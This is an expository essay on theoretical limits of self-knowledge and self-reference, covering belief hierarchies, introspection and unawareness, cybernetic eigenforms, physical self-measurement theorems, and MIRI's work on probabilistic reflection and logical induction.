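Suppose a coin lies under a cup and Bob may have peeked. Ann's first-level belief is that heads has probability 0.5. Her second-level belief covers the coin and Bob's first-level belief together:

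| | Bob is certain of the right answer | Bob thinks it is 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| heads | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| tails | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Her third-level belief also covers Bob's second-level belief, and so on indefinitely. Mertens and Zamir require that each level agree with the ones below it, as the row for heads here adds up to 0.5, and that each player be certain of her own lower-level beliefs, which is introspection again. Oyama's *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge* (2015) derives the last step from Kolmogorov's extension theorem, which combines matching probabilities at all the finite levels into one distribution over the whole sequence.

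The outcome is a set T of types. With two players and a set S of basic facts, it satisfies

T = the set of all probability distributions over S × T,

where "=" means that the two sides match one to one and have the same structure. So a type for Ann is simply a distribution over the facts and Bob's types, and no further level is missing. Brandenburger and Dekel gave a more elementary construction in *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge* (1993), which shows what closes the model. If Ann's levels agree with one another, they determine a belief about Bob's type. But she might think Bob's own levels disagree, in which case his type determines no such belief about hers. It therefore has to be common knowledge that everyone's levels agree. Given that, Aumann's assumption about the partitions costs nothing, provided the states include the types.

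A set T can match the probability distributions over itself, although Cantor's diagonal argument shows that it cannot match all of its own subsets. Probability distributions obey a continuity condition that limits how many of them there are. For example, if Ann is certain that Bob has picked some whole number, there must be a limit below which she puts at least 99 percent of her probability, because her beliefs about the finite stages fix her belief about the whole.

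Knowledge has no such continuity. Ann may know that Bob has picked a whole number without knowing any upper limit on it. *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank* (Heifetz and Samet, 1998) proves that, as a result, no universal space exists for knowledge. It presents the proof as a story about two drinkers. Being sober at stage 0 means knowing how a coin fell. Being sober at stage 1 means knowing whether the other drinker was sober at stage 0, and so on. Each drinker eventually gets drunk and stays drunk for the remaining finite stages.

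After all the finite stages comes stage ω, where being sober means knowing whether the other drinker's final binge began at an even or an odd stage. Nobody can work this out from the finite stages, because a drinker who has been drunk since stage 5, for example, cannot rule out that the other's final binge began at stage 8, or at stage 9. So stage ω adds something new, stage ω + 1 is about who was sober at ω, and the stages continue through all the ordinals, the numbers that extend counting past infinity. A space with more stages does not fit inside one with fewer, so for any space proposed as universal, some other space is too complex to fit inside it.

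The theorem needs at least two players, because with only one, "she knows that she knows E" is the same event as "she knows E". In *Hierarchies of knowledge*, Heifetz and Samet (1999) construct a standard space for each ordinal, so the series of spaces, like Tarski's hierarchy of languages, has no last member.

### What Ann believes about Bob's assumption

So far the players' knowledge has been about events, whether or not anyone could describe them. Brandenburger and Keisler asked in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (2006) what happens if the players can use the same language as the theorist who models them. They say that someone assumes a statement if it is her strongest belief, the one that implies all her others. Their theorem comes from this sentence:

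Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then in her view Bob has assumed something true, so she does not believe it is wrong. If she does not believe it is wrong, then in her view Bob's assumption about her is mistaken, so she does believe it is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so nobody can have this combination of beliefs.

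The formal version has a set of states for Ann and a set of states for Bob. In each state, a player considers some of the other player's states possible, and I will say that the state "sees" them. Every state sees at least one state, and each player has some state that does not see all of the other player's states. A state believes a set of the other player's states if all the states it sees are in the set, and assumes the set if it sees exactly the states in the set. A model is complete for a language if, for every non-empty set of one player's states that the language can define, some state of the other player assumes that set.

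Let D be the set of Ann's states x such that no state of Bob that x sees also sees x. D is the counterpart of "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". Suppose that in state a, Ann believes that Bob assumes D. Then every state of Bob that a sees must see exactly the members of D.

1. Suppose a is in D. It sees some state b of Bob, and because a is in D, b does not see a. But b sees every member of D, so b does see a.
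2. Suppose a is not in D. Then a sees some state b that sees it back. But b sees only members of D, so a is in D.

Both cases are contradictory, so there is no state in which Ann believes that Bob assumes D. A complete model would have a state in which Bob assumes D and a state in which Ann assumes, and so believes, that he does. (Three simpler statements, beginning with "Bob rules nothing out", guarantee that D is not empty.) Hence no model is complete for its own first-order language, which has "not", "and", "or", "every" and "some", along with a word for "sees". There is always a statement that is true of one player in some state but that the other can never assume.

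This is unsurprising for finite models. If Ann and Bob have three states each, Bob's states form seven non-empty sets, and Ann can assume at most three of them, one in each of her states. Brandenburger had already used Cantor's theorem to extend this counting argument to infinite models whose language can define every set. But an ordinary language has only countably many formulas, so an infinite model has enough states for every set the language can define. The obstacle is then the formula that defines D. Samson Abramsky and Jonathan Zvesper later derived the result from a two-person form of Lawvere's theorem.

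Unlike the informal argument, the formal proof doesn't use Ann's beliefs about her own beliefs. The gap remains whether players know all of their own beliefs or none of them. It disappears if we require completeness in only one direction, since we can give Ann a separate state for every set of Bob's states. The gap also depends on requiring that players can assume every possible statement, not just believe it. If they only have to be able to believe each one, complete models are easy to build, because when Ann considers only one of Bob's states possible, she believes every set that contains it.

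Brandenburger and Keisler's main remedy is to remove "not" from the players' language. Complete models exist for the language that keeps "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes". Ann and Bob can still say that Ann sees a state of Bob that sees her back, which is the opposite of D, but they cannot express D. Like Tarski, they restrict the language, but they can leave the players with far more of it than he does.

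This matters to game theorists because some justifications of standard ways to solve games require complete models. These justifications already restrict the language, in effect, by placing technical conditions on which sets a player can assume. Brandenburger and Keisler leave open whether some logic could express notions such as rationality, have complete models for every game, and still yield the familiar solutions.

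### Knowing that one knows, inch by inch

None of this shows that real people have the introspection they have in partition models. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues against positive introspection using the example of a man who looks at a distant tree, say 600 inches tall, and cannot judge its height to the inch.

1. The man knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
2. By positive introspection, he knows that he knows this.
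3. He also knows the limits of his eyesight: if the tree were 1 inch tall, he would not know that it was not 0 inches tall.
4. From lines 2 and 3 he deduces, and so knows, that the tree is not 1 inch tall.
5. Repeating the argument, he comes to know that the tree is not 2 inches tall, not 3, and eventually not 600.

But it is 600 inches tall, and nobody can know something false. Williamson gives up positive introspection. Line 3 relies on the principle that knowledge needs a margin for error, which means someone can know something only if it would still be true in a slightly different case.

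Let the states be the tree's possible heights, and suppose that at each height the man considers possible every height within 10 inches of it. At 600 inches he knows that the tree is at least 590 inches tall. But he considers 590 possible, and there he would know only that it is at least 580. So he does not know that he knows it is at least 590. Each further "knows that" lowers the bound by another 10 inches, so after sixty of them it is zero. As with the guard who ignores silence, the sets of possibilities overlap, so they do not form a partition.

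A reply based on Joseph Halpern's *Intransitivity and Vagueness* (2008) is to include in the state how tall the tree looks. If it looks 600 inches tall, the man considers every height from 590 to 610 possible, but only in states where it looks 600. States in which the tree looks equally tall then form a cell, and introspection holds again. The principle behind line 3 is now false, because a tree may be 590 inches tall and look 600, and the man then knows that it is at least 590 with no margin for error.

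Williamson would deny that this is knowledge, because the man came so close to being wrong. He also argues that people are no better at judging exactly how things look to them than at judging trees. The reply therefore works for a knower with an inner reading it can register without error. The box with the memory cell has such a reading, because its cell holds only 0 or 1. A person squinting at a tree probably does not, so positive introspection is a better assumption about digital devices than about people.

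### What has never crossed one's mind

Negative introspection has a more obvious problem. Someone who has never thought of leaks does not know that there is a leak, and does not know that she doesn't know it. A partition cannot represent this. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) showed that a looser model, such as the one for the guard who ignores silence, cannot represent it either.

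Write U(E) for "she is unaware of E". Their argument uses four conditions:

- If she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it.
- She never knows that she is unaware of a particular event.
- If she is unaware of E, she is unaware that she is unaware of it.
- She knows Ω, the event that holds in every state.

Suppose she is unaware of E. By the third condition she is unaware of U(E), so by the first she does not know that she does not know U(E). But by the second she does not know U(E) at any state, so "she does not know U(E)" is the event Ω, which she knows by the fourth condition. This is a contradiction, so she is never unaware of anything.

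The guard who ignores silence shows where such a model breaks down. On a quiet night she does not know that there is a fire and does not know that she doesn't, so she seems to be unaware of fires. But she does not know in any state that she is unaware of them. The statement "I do not know that I am unaware of fires" is therefore true in every state, so she knows it. Someone who had never thought of fires could hardly know that.

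Rathke (2023) replies in *On the state-space model of unawareness* that the fourth condition begs the question, because any agent with real unawareness violates it. This is plausible, since a person who has never thought of leaks does not know that there either is or isn't a leak. But with K as defined above, the fourth condition holds automatically, because every set of possibilities lies inside Ω. Rejecting the condition therefore means changing the model's definition of knowledge, and Rathke proposes a more general operator.

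*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) keeps strong principles of knowledge and changes the states instead. It uses several state spaces, some with richer vocabularies than others. A guard who has never thought of leaks reasons in a space whose only states are "fire" and "no fire". That space has no event "leak" for her to know or wonder about. She can have full introspection about everything she is able to consider. The fact that she has missed something exists only in a richer space, where someone else can know it.

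## An observer inside the system it observes

The guard who has never thought of leaks lacks a concept. A physical observer with every concept it needs still faces a different limit, because it has to use its own parts to record what it observes, and those parts belong to the world it is observing.

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, began in the 1940s by describing systems from outside. A typical example was a loop in which a sensor measures a room's temperature, a comparator compares the reading with a target, and a heater acts on the difference. In 1967 the anthropologist Margaret Mead proposed to the American Society for Cybernetics that it apply cybernetics to itself. The physicist Heinz von Foerster published her address as "Cybernetics of Cybernetics" and went on to develop second-order cybernetics, in which observers study systems that observe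 and count themselves among those systems.

Von Foerster argued that it takes a brain to write a theory of the brain, so a complete theory of the brain has to account for its own writing. He discouraged talk of a third order of cybernetics because, in his view, cyberneticians either include themselves in what they study or they don't. Tarski had responded to self-reference with an endless hierarchy of languages, whereas von Foerster wanted a single level that included the observer.

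### Stable objects as fixed points

A chair looks different from every side, but we keep seeing the same chair. Von Foerster suggested that familiar objects are the fixed points of the operations by which we perceive them. In *Reflexivity and Eigenform*, the mathematician Louis Kauffman writes this as O(A) = A, where O is the observer's operation and A is an eigenform, an object that the operation leaves unchanged. Applying O once is an observation, and applying it again to the result is a meta-observation.

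Two operations on numbers show what can happen. The first, x → 1 + 1/x, replaces a number with one plus its reciprocal. The second, x → 1 − x, restricted to 0 and 1, swaps them.

| Round | 1 + 1/x, starting from 1 | 1 + 1/x, starting from 10 | 1 − x, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.909 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.667 | 1.524 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.656 | 0 |
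| 5 | 1.625 | 1.604 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.615 | 1.624 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.619 | 1.616 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.618 | 1.619 | 0 |

Both middle columns approach 1.618, the positive solution of x = 1 + 1/x. The last column alternates forever, like the box with the inverter. The equation x = 1 − x has the solution ½, but that is not one of the two available values.

A fixed point can also exist without repeated observation leading to it. The equation x = 1 + 1/x has a second solution, about −0.618. If we start close to it, at −0.61, the numbers move away and are near 1.618 after about a dozen rounds. Kauffman discusses the sum 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + …, whose running totals 1, 3, 7, 15 come from repeating x → 1 + 2x. The only fixed point of that operation is −1, and the totals get further from it with each step. But in a computer that keeps only four binary digits, 1111 behaves like −1, since adding 1 to it gives 0000. The same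 operation then produces 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111, and stays at 1111.

A stable result is also not necessarily an accurate one. Any positive starting number leads to 1.618, so the result depends only on the operation. Von Foerster accepted something similar about people, holding that a person's answer to an undecidable question describes that person. But an operation that is supposed to inform an observer about the world needs more than one fixed point. Rounding to the nearest whole number, for example, turns 3.2 into 3 and 7.9 into 8. Rounding again changes neither result, and each still carries some information about the original number.

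### A fixed point for every operation

The operation "draw a box around it" changes any finite drawing, but it leaves an infinite nest of ever smaller boxes unchanged, since adding one more box on the outside gives the same nest. Nobody can draw the infinite nest, as Kauffman acknowledges. We imagine it as the completion of a process.

Kauffman's general construction starts with a domain in which any entity can act on any other, where xy is the result of x acting on y. For any operation F, it defines a new entity G by Gx = F(xx). Substituting G for x gives GG = F(GG), so GG is a fixed point of F. This is the positive half of Lawvere's theorem.

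The construction assumes that G belongs to the domain. Kauffman calls a domain reflexive if every process we can define using its entities is also one of its entities, which is a very strong closure assumption. A domain containing only 0 and 1 does not meet it, because there are four operations on two digits and only two entities to represent them. If a reflexive domain has an operation "not", it must also have an entity that equals its own negation. When the entities are programs, GG may be a program that never returns anything.

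Kauffman thinks of a reflexive domain as something that grows as each new process gets a name and joins it. This makes the theorem less useful to an observer than it first appears, because the solution it guarantees to O(A) = A may be one that the observer can name but never finish computing.

### Organisational closure in living things

Biologists use "closure" in a different sense. In a living cell, enzymes build the membrane, the membrane holds the enzymes together, and other processes in the cell replace both as they wear out. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) defines organisational closure as a circle of causes like this one, through which a living thing keeps making whatever it needs to go on existing. The paper traces a family of related notions back to 1952. These include Robert Rosen's closure to efficient causation, Humberto Maturana and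 Francisco Varela's operational closure, and the more recent "closure of constraints".

Rubin and colleagues warn against confusing organisational closure with feedback or with recursive algorithms. A thermostat has feedback, but it doesn't manufacture its own sensor. Organisational closure also does not imply closure under self-observation, because nothing in its definition requires a cell to represent its membrane. Conversely, the box on the workbench could have an excellent self-model and still depend on someone else to replace its battery.

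They also argue that no algorithm can fully characterise organisational closure, although computers can simulate aspects of it. They present this claim as an interpretation. Even if it is right, it is about how living things come to exist and persist, and does not settle how much they can find out about themselves.

### One bit observing two

In *Physical Unknowables*, Svozil calls observers intrinsic if they cannot step outside the system they examine. Information flows both ways between such an observer and its object, so the boundary between them is largely a matter of convention. For a physical device, an observation is a state of the device that carries information about something. Closure then requires that the device's possible states distinguish every state of the whole system, including the device.

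In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result covers classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or by chance. For finite classical systems, the proof requires only counting.

A system of two bits can serve as an example. One bit is the device, and the other is the rest of the world. The device is meant to copy the other bit.

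| State of the whole | Device | Rest | Is the copy correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The whole has four states but the device has only two, so at least two states of the whole must share a record. Here 00 and 01 share the record 0, while 10 and 11 share the record 1. The same problem arises with a bigger device. If the device has n bits and the rest of the system has k, each of the 2ⁿ possible records is compatible with 2ᵏ states of the whole.

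The counting argument fails for systems with infinitely many states, because an infinite set can be paired one to one with a part of itself. But two states of the whole system can still agree about the device and differ elsewhere, and nothing in the device reflects that difference. Mayburov (2008), in *Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse*, describes this as the obvious origin of Breuer's result in the classical case: the device has fewer independently variable quantities than the system that contains it.

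The theorem assumes that the rest of the system can vary while the device stays the same. If the copying never fails, only 00 and 11 occur, and a one-bit device can identify the state of the whole system, including itself. But it cannot tell 00 from 01, which differ only in whether the copy is correct. A device that is assumed to be reliable may therefore identify the complete state of its world, but its record cannot confirm that assumption. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* reached a similar conclusion by a diagonal argument, for observers that can exchange the roles of "yes" and "no". The two-bit example shows that the limit exists even without this exchange.

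More memory would let the device record past states of both bits, but the new memory is also part of the present state. Svozil cites Karl Popper's 1950 comparison with Tristram Shandy, the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel, who falls further and further behind in his autobiography because writing about events takes him much longer than living them.

### What a quantum device cannot see from inside

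In quantum mechanics, the missing information can also concern the link between the device and its object. A particle's spin may be in a superposition of up and down. When a device measures the spin, the pair enters a superposition of "spin up, device shows up" and "spin down, device shows down", according to the standard equation. In a mixture, by contrast, one of these two combinations holds in each run, and chance determines which.

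Any measurement on the device alone gives the same statistics for the superposition and the mixture. Someone outside can tell them apart by measuring the particle and the device together. Mayburov gives a joint quantity that, when up and down are equally likely, always has one value in the superposition but has that value in only half the runs of the mixture. The device cannot access this quantity while serving as the record of the spin. Breuer (1996), in *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements*, concludes that a device may systematically mistake the superposition for the mixture.

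Mayburov goes further and argues that the device must therefore register one definite outcome at random, so physicists need no separate rule for the "collapse" of a superposition. According to Mayburov, Breuer had concluded the opposite about individual runs. Mayburov's inference seems too quick, because a device's inability to register a superposition does not imply that one outcome occurs and the other doesn't. He also has to assume that the outcomes occur with the usual quantum probabilities.

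### Adding a monitor

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) argue in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* that a system can never complete its self-model by adding a component that monitors the others. They consider a finite system and a finite environment that are separable, meaning they are not quantum-entangled. The two exchange information only through a boundary, which carries far fewer bits than either contains.

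To interpret the bits at its boundary, a system needs standards of comparison, as a carpenter needs a metre stick. Physicists call such a standard a reference frame, and here it has to consist of parts of the system. The theorem is that a system cannot use a reference frame to determine how large that frame is, how many boundary bits it reads, or what it would output for every input. The system also cannot determine these things for its other frames, and one component cannot determine how another component's frames behave.

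Fields and colleagues base their proof on the fact that a frame that reads more than a few bits takes more two-state parts to build than the number of bits it reads. They conclude that it has too little access to count its own parts. The theorem has to be about what a system can find out by observing, which is how they interpret it, and not about what a system can contain. A number as large as a million fits into twenty bits, so a manufacturer could store the right number in the device. Systems can have models of themselves, but they cannot build them from observation alone or test them by observation. The self-printing program is therefore no counterexample, because its complete self-description was put there by a programmer.

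For classical systems, Fields and colleagues derive the result from Edward Moore's theorem that no finite series of input-output experiments can determine what a black box computes. For example, a box that has printed 0 at each of a thousand button presses may still print 1 at the next. Someone who knew that any change had to come within the first 500 presses could stop there, but this requires knowing how large the mechanism is, which, according to the theorem, the system cannot learn from its own observations.

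If the box gets a second memory cell that monitors the first, the theorem applies to the new cell as well, because it has access to the old one only through some interface. Nothing monitors the new cell's own workings, and a third cell would have the same problem. Fields and colleagues conclude that a system can always receive inputs that it could not have predicted, however many layers it has. Perfect prediction would require the system to become entangled with its environment, and the two would then no longer be separate systems.

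They compare this with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, reading "received" as "true" and "predicted" as "provable". The comparison is loose because Gödel constructs a particular sentence and shows that it has no proof, whereas their result follows from limited access and doesn't produce a particular unpredictable input.

Fields and colleagues also apply the theorem to artificial neural networks. During training, a controller switches a network between processing data and adjusting its connections, but neither the controller nor the network has access to the function the network computes. They expect networks that explain their own behaviour to confabulate, as people do. The theorem supports only the weaker claim that observation from inside cannot guarantee a full and correct explanation. People outside the network can still test whether a particular explanation is right.

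### Wolpert's inference devices

Breuer's argument depends on the device being only a part of the whole. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, obtains limits that depend neither on the size of the device nor on the laws of physics. He defines an inference device as a pair of functions, X and Y, on the set U of all possible histories of the universe. For each history, X gives the device's setup, including the question it has to answer, and Y gives its conclusion, "yes" or "no". *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) likewise reduces an observing agent to such a pair of functions.

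A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can have, the device can be set up so that it correctly answers "Does the quantity have this value?" in every history with that setup. The definition does not involve time, so it covers prediction, observation and memory.

No device can infer its own conclusion, because neither "yes" nor "no" would be a correct answer to "Is your conclusion 'no'?" The box with the inverter leads to the same contradiction, but here it arises without any wiring.

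The same idea works for questions that look as if they concern the outside world. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had claimed that a sufficiently powerful intelligence could predict the entire future from the present. Wolpert replies with a computer in a deterministic universe:

1. At noon, the computer will display "yes" or "no".
2. Let G be the set of all states that the universe could be in at noon with "yes" on the display. The laws of physics turn each of them into a state at one o'clock. Call the set of these later states H.
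3. Ask the computer whether the state of the universe at one o'clock will lie outside H.
4. If the display shows "yes", the noon state is in G, so the later state is in H and the right answer was "no".
5. If the display shows "no", the noon state is outside G. Classical laws never merge two states into one, so the later state is outside H and the right answer was "yes".

The computer fails however fast it is and however long it has run, even if someone loads the right answer into it beforehand. Wolpert says that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense", and the qualification matters because the question about one o'clock is really a question about the noon display, and a different computer could answer it.

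That other computer has a limit too. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Wolpert proves that two distinguishable devices cannot both infer each other. If they could, the first device would have a setup that makes its conclusion agree with the second's, and the second would have a setup that makes its conclusion the opposite of the first's. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups, and in that history the first device's conclusion would have to be its own opposite. So when two freely adjustable observers observe each other, at least one has a blind spot.

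Wolpert also defines strong inference, in which one device can put another into any setup and infer the conclusion the other then reaches. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if they are not freely adjustable.

### A self-check that always passes

These limits are compatible with von Foerster's eigenforms, because a self-description can be stable and still be wrong. Suppose a device reads a bit through a sensor that inverts every reading. It checks itself by reading the bit again and comparing the results. If the bit has not changed, the results agree, so the device keeps the entry "my sensor works" in its self-model. Every further check leaves the entry unchanged, which makes it an eigenform of the checking routine. The entry would be just as stable if the sensor worked.

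A second sensor of a different design would disagree with the first, revealing that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. Outside events may help, as when a squirrel misjudges its strength and misses a branch. This fits Fields and colleagues' view that systems can learn about themselves only under supervision from their environment. Still, the squirrel learns of the fall through its own senses, so it gets evidence against one self-model but never proof of another.

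### Coarse self-models

The theorems may seem to forbid something that no organism attempts. Fields and colleagues give examples. An immune system needs no map of the body, since it attacks what it recognises as foreign and treats everything else as "self". The networks that control a cell's genes respond to chemical signals that summarise the cell's state, and they cannot distinguish changes that began inside the cell from changes that began outside. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people explained their own behaviour using common theories about why people act, and often missed the actual causes. A musician absorbed in playing may have hardly any conscious self-model, and may play worse when they start to think about it.

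This objection is right about everyday life. An organism needs a self-model good enough for the decisions it has to make, and the theorems give no reason to think it can't have one. The theorems matter more when someone wants a guarantee, for example when the only evidence that a device works is its own report. A coarse self-model is then adequate only for faults that show up in it. Autoimmune disease is one case where the body's rough rule goes wrong.

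The theorems also allow a good deal of exact self-knowledge. Under Breuer's result, a device can record every quantity of interest, as the one-bit device does when its copying never fails, provided it doesn't have to distinguish every state of the whole system. Wolpert proves that for any single quantity there is an inference device that infers it, and that under a mild condition one device can infer all the quantities on a list. A device here is a pair of functions that meets the definition, so the proof doesn't show that anyone can build one. An idealised agent can even have an exact model of itself among its hypotheses, as long as it doesn't have to obtain that model by measuring itself.

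## A reasoner with probabilities about its own probabilities

The box with the inverter fails because it can print only 0 or 1. A reasoner that can answer "one half" seems better placed, since the operation x → 1 − x leaves ½ unchanged. But a language for probabilities also contains new sentences, such as:

M: My probability for this sentence is below ½.

Here, a reasoner makes an observation when it assigns a probability to a sentence, and a meta-observation when that sentence is about its own probabilities. Closure means that the reasoner must handle both kinds of sentence by the same rules. If the language includes arithmetic and a symbol for the reasoner's probabilities, Gödel's construction produces M.

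Suppose the reasoner gives M probability x and is certain that it does. If x is below ½, the reasoner is certain that M is true, so its probability for M is 1. If x is ½ or more, it is certain that M is false, so its probability for M is 0. Neither result agrees with x, so no reasoner can give M an exact probability and also be certain of that value. The players in Mertens and Zamir's model can be certain of their own beliefs because those beliefs are about events, and the model need not contain an event corresponding to M.

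### Certainty up to an interval

At a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2012, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to keep the exact probability but give up certainty about it. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. Although a language cannot contain its own truth predicate, it can contain a symbol for its own "subjective probability". The draft's objection to approaches like Kripke's is that they put no limit on how many sentences stay undefined, including many harmless sentences about the language itself.

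The construction starts with a theory T that includes arithmetic and adds a symbol, Pr, for the reasoner's probabilities. The probabilities have to be coherent, which means:

- logical truths have probability 1 and contradictions have probability 0;
- logically equivalent sentences have the same probability;
- Pr(A) = Pr(A and B) + Pr(A and not B), for all sentences A and B.

A coherent reasoner behaves as if it had spread a total weight of 1 over possible worlds, each of which makes every sentence either true or false, without contradiction. Pr(A), the probability it gives to a sentence A, is the total weight of the worlds in which A is true. The reasoner also gives every axiom of T probability 1.

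Coherence does not prevent the reasoner from being badly wrong about itself. It could give "snow is white" probability 1 and give "my probability for 'snow is white' is 1" probability 0. An obvious remedy is to require, for every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

a < Pr(A) < b if and only if Pr("a < Pr(A) < b") = 1.

No coherent reasoner meets this requirement. Let N be the sentence "My probability for this sentence is below 1", and let a = −1 and b = 1. By the requirement, Pr(N) is below 1 if and only if the reasoner is certain that Pr(N) is below 1. But "Pr(N) is below 1" is N itself, so Pr(N) is below 1 if and only if it equals 1, which is a contradiction.

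Christiano and his colleagues therefore keep only one direction, the probabilistic reflection principle:

if a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(A) < b") = 1.

The principle determines the probability of M:

1. Suppose Pr(M) is below ½. Then the reasoner is certain that it is below ½, which is what M states, so Pr(M) is 1. This is a contradiction.
2. Suppose Pr(M) is above ½. Then the reasoner is certain that it is above ½, and so that M is false, which makes Pr(M) equal to 0. This is also a contradiction.
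3. So Pr(M) is exactly ½. The reasoner is certain that the value lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and so on. Each of these intervals extends to both sides of ½, so none of them settles whether M is true.

The reasoner gives probability ½ to its probability for M being below ½, and probability ½ to it being ½ or more. This is possible, even though ½ is the only ordinary number inside all the intervals, because some structures that satisfy the axioms contain extra numbers, like the ones behind Artemov's complaint about Con(PA). One divided by such a number is positive but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. In the reasoner's possible worlds, its probability for M may differ from ½ by an amount of this kind.

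These tiny differences can make the reasoner wrong. By the same steps, Pr(N) has to be exactly 1, because any lower value would make the reasoner certain of N. So the reasoner is certain that its probability for N is below 1, which is false. But the principle keeps such errors very small. If the reasoner gives any positive probability to "Pr(A) is at least a and at most b", that statement is true.

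### Why such probabilities exist

So far the argument shows only what the reasoner's probabilities must be like if they exist. For M alone, it is easy to see that they do. Each row below gives a supposed value of Pr(M) and the probabilities that a reasoner could still assign to M if it is certain that Pr(M) lies in every interval around that value.

| Supposed value | What the reasoner is certain of | Possible probabilities for M |
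|---|---|---|
| below ½ | M | only 1 |
| exactly ½ | neither M nor its negation | anything from 0 to 1 |
| above ½ | the negation of M | only 0 |

Only ½ appears among its own possible probabilities. On a graph, the first and last rows are flat lines at heights 1 and 0, and the middle row is a vertical line joining them. Without the vertical line, the diagonal, where input equals output, would pass through the gap between the flat lines.

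The general proof does this for all sentences at once. Let C be the set of coherent probability functions that give every axiom of T probability 1. For each function p in C, let f(p) be the set of functions in C that give probability 1 to the sentence "a < Pr(A) < b" whenever a < p(A) < b. A function p that belongs to f(p) satisfies the reflection principle.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a function exists if C and f meet certain conditions, as *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* sketches. C must be compact, meaning roughly that every infinite sequence in C has a subsequence that converges to a member of C. Both C and each f(p) must be non-empty and contain the average of any two of their members. The set f(p) is non-empty because we can take any structure that satisfies T and interpret the symbol Pr as p.

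The remaining condition is that f has a closed graph, which means that if functions p₁, p₂, … approach p, functions q₁, q₂, … approach q, and each qₖ belongs to f(pₖ), then q belongs to f(p). This step needs open intervals, which exclude their endpoints. If p(A) lies strictly between a and b, so does pₖ(A) for every large enough k. Those qₖ then assign probability 1 to the statement that Pr(A) lies between a and b, and so does their limit q. If the list also contained exact statements such as "Pr(A) = ½", the step would fail, because the values pₖ(A) could approach ½ without reaching it.

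### What the reflection principle does not provide

Kakutani's theorem gives no method for calculating the probabilities, and no program can calculate them. If a program could, it could also accept every sentence whose calculated probability was closer to 1 than to 0 and reject the rest. It would then accept everything T proves and reject everything T refutes, which no program can do for a consistent theory with enough arithmetic.

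The reasoner also cannot be certain of the reflection principle itself. The *Walkthrough* reports that a contradiction follows if it gives the general statement probability 1. The sentence N shows how, if the reasoner is also certain that it is coherent:

1. By the principle, the reasoner is certain that if Pr(N) is below 1, then it gives "Pr(N) is below 1" probability 1.
2. "Pr(N) is below 1" is N. So the reasoner is certain that if Pr(N) is below 1, then Pr(N) is 1.
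3. Hence it is certain that Pr(N) is not below 1, and so that N is false. Pr(N) is therefore 0, but it has to be 1.

This contradiction requires only one instance of the principle, the one about N. According to the *Walkthrough*, nobody knew whether some weaker principle could be useful, true of the reasoner, and also something the reasoner is certain of. Christiano and his colleagues describe Tarski's theorem as in some sense an artefact of demanding infinite precision. That is fair for statements about individual probabilities, which the reasoner gets right to any desired precision, but it does not cover the reasoner's endorsement of its own principle, where allowing a tiny error does not help.

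*How to express self-referential probability* instead extends Kripke's construction to probabilities. For some sentences, the construction may establish only that the probability is somewhere from 0 to 1. This avoids false certainty, but it can leave a reasoner with no guidance on how to bet on them.

### Prices for unproved sentences

A reasoner that a programmer could write has to be uncertain about more than paradoxes. DupocBot either finds a proof within its limit or does not, which leaves open how probable a sentence is before anyone has proved or refuted it. Levine presents logical induction as one answer to that question.

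Ordinary probability theory can't represent uncertainty about the logical consequences of what one believes, because it requires a coherent reasoner to be certain of all of them. People are often uncertain about such consequences. For example, we might know exactly how a program works and that it will print the 87,653rd digit of π, but not have worked out the digit. If the digit is a 7, arithmetic proves that it is, so a coherent reasoner would already be certain of it.

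*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) replaces coherence with a weaker standard. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 0.7. The reasoner publishes new prices every day and has to buy and sell at those prices. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process releases theorems. On day n, it might release every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

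A trader is a rule that sets how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell each day. The number may depend on all the prices so far, including today's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price never causes a sudden change in the amount traded. A trader is efficient if the time needed to write down its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and the deductive process releases a proof on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. Before the proof arrives, the trader could lose at most $4.50, if the sentence turned out to be false. From day 10 on, each share is worth $1, so the trader is $5 ahead on day 10 and $500 ahead on day 1,000. A trader exploits the market if it can gain without limit while risking only a limited loss.

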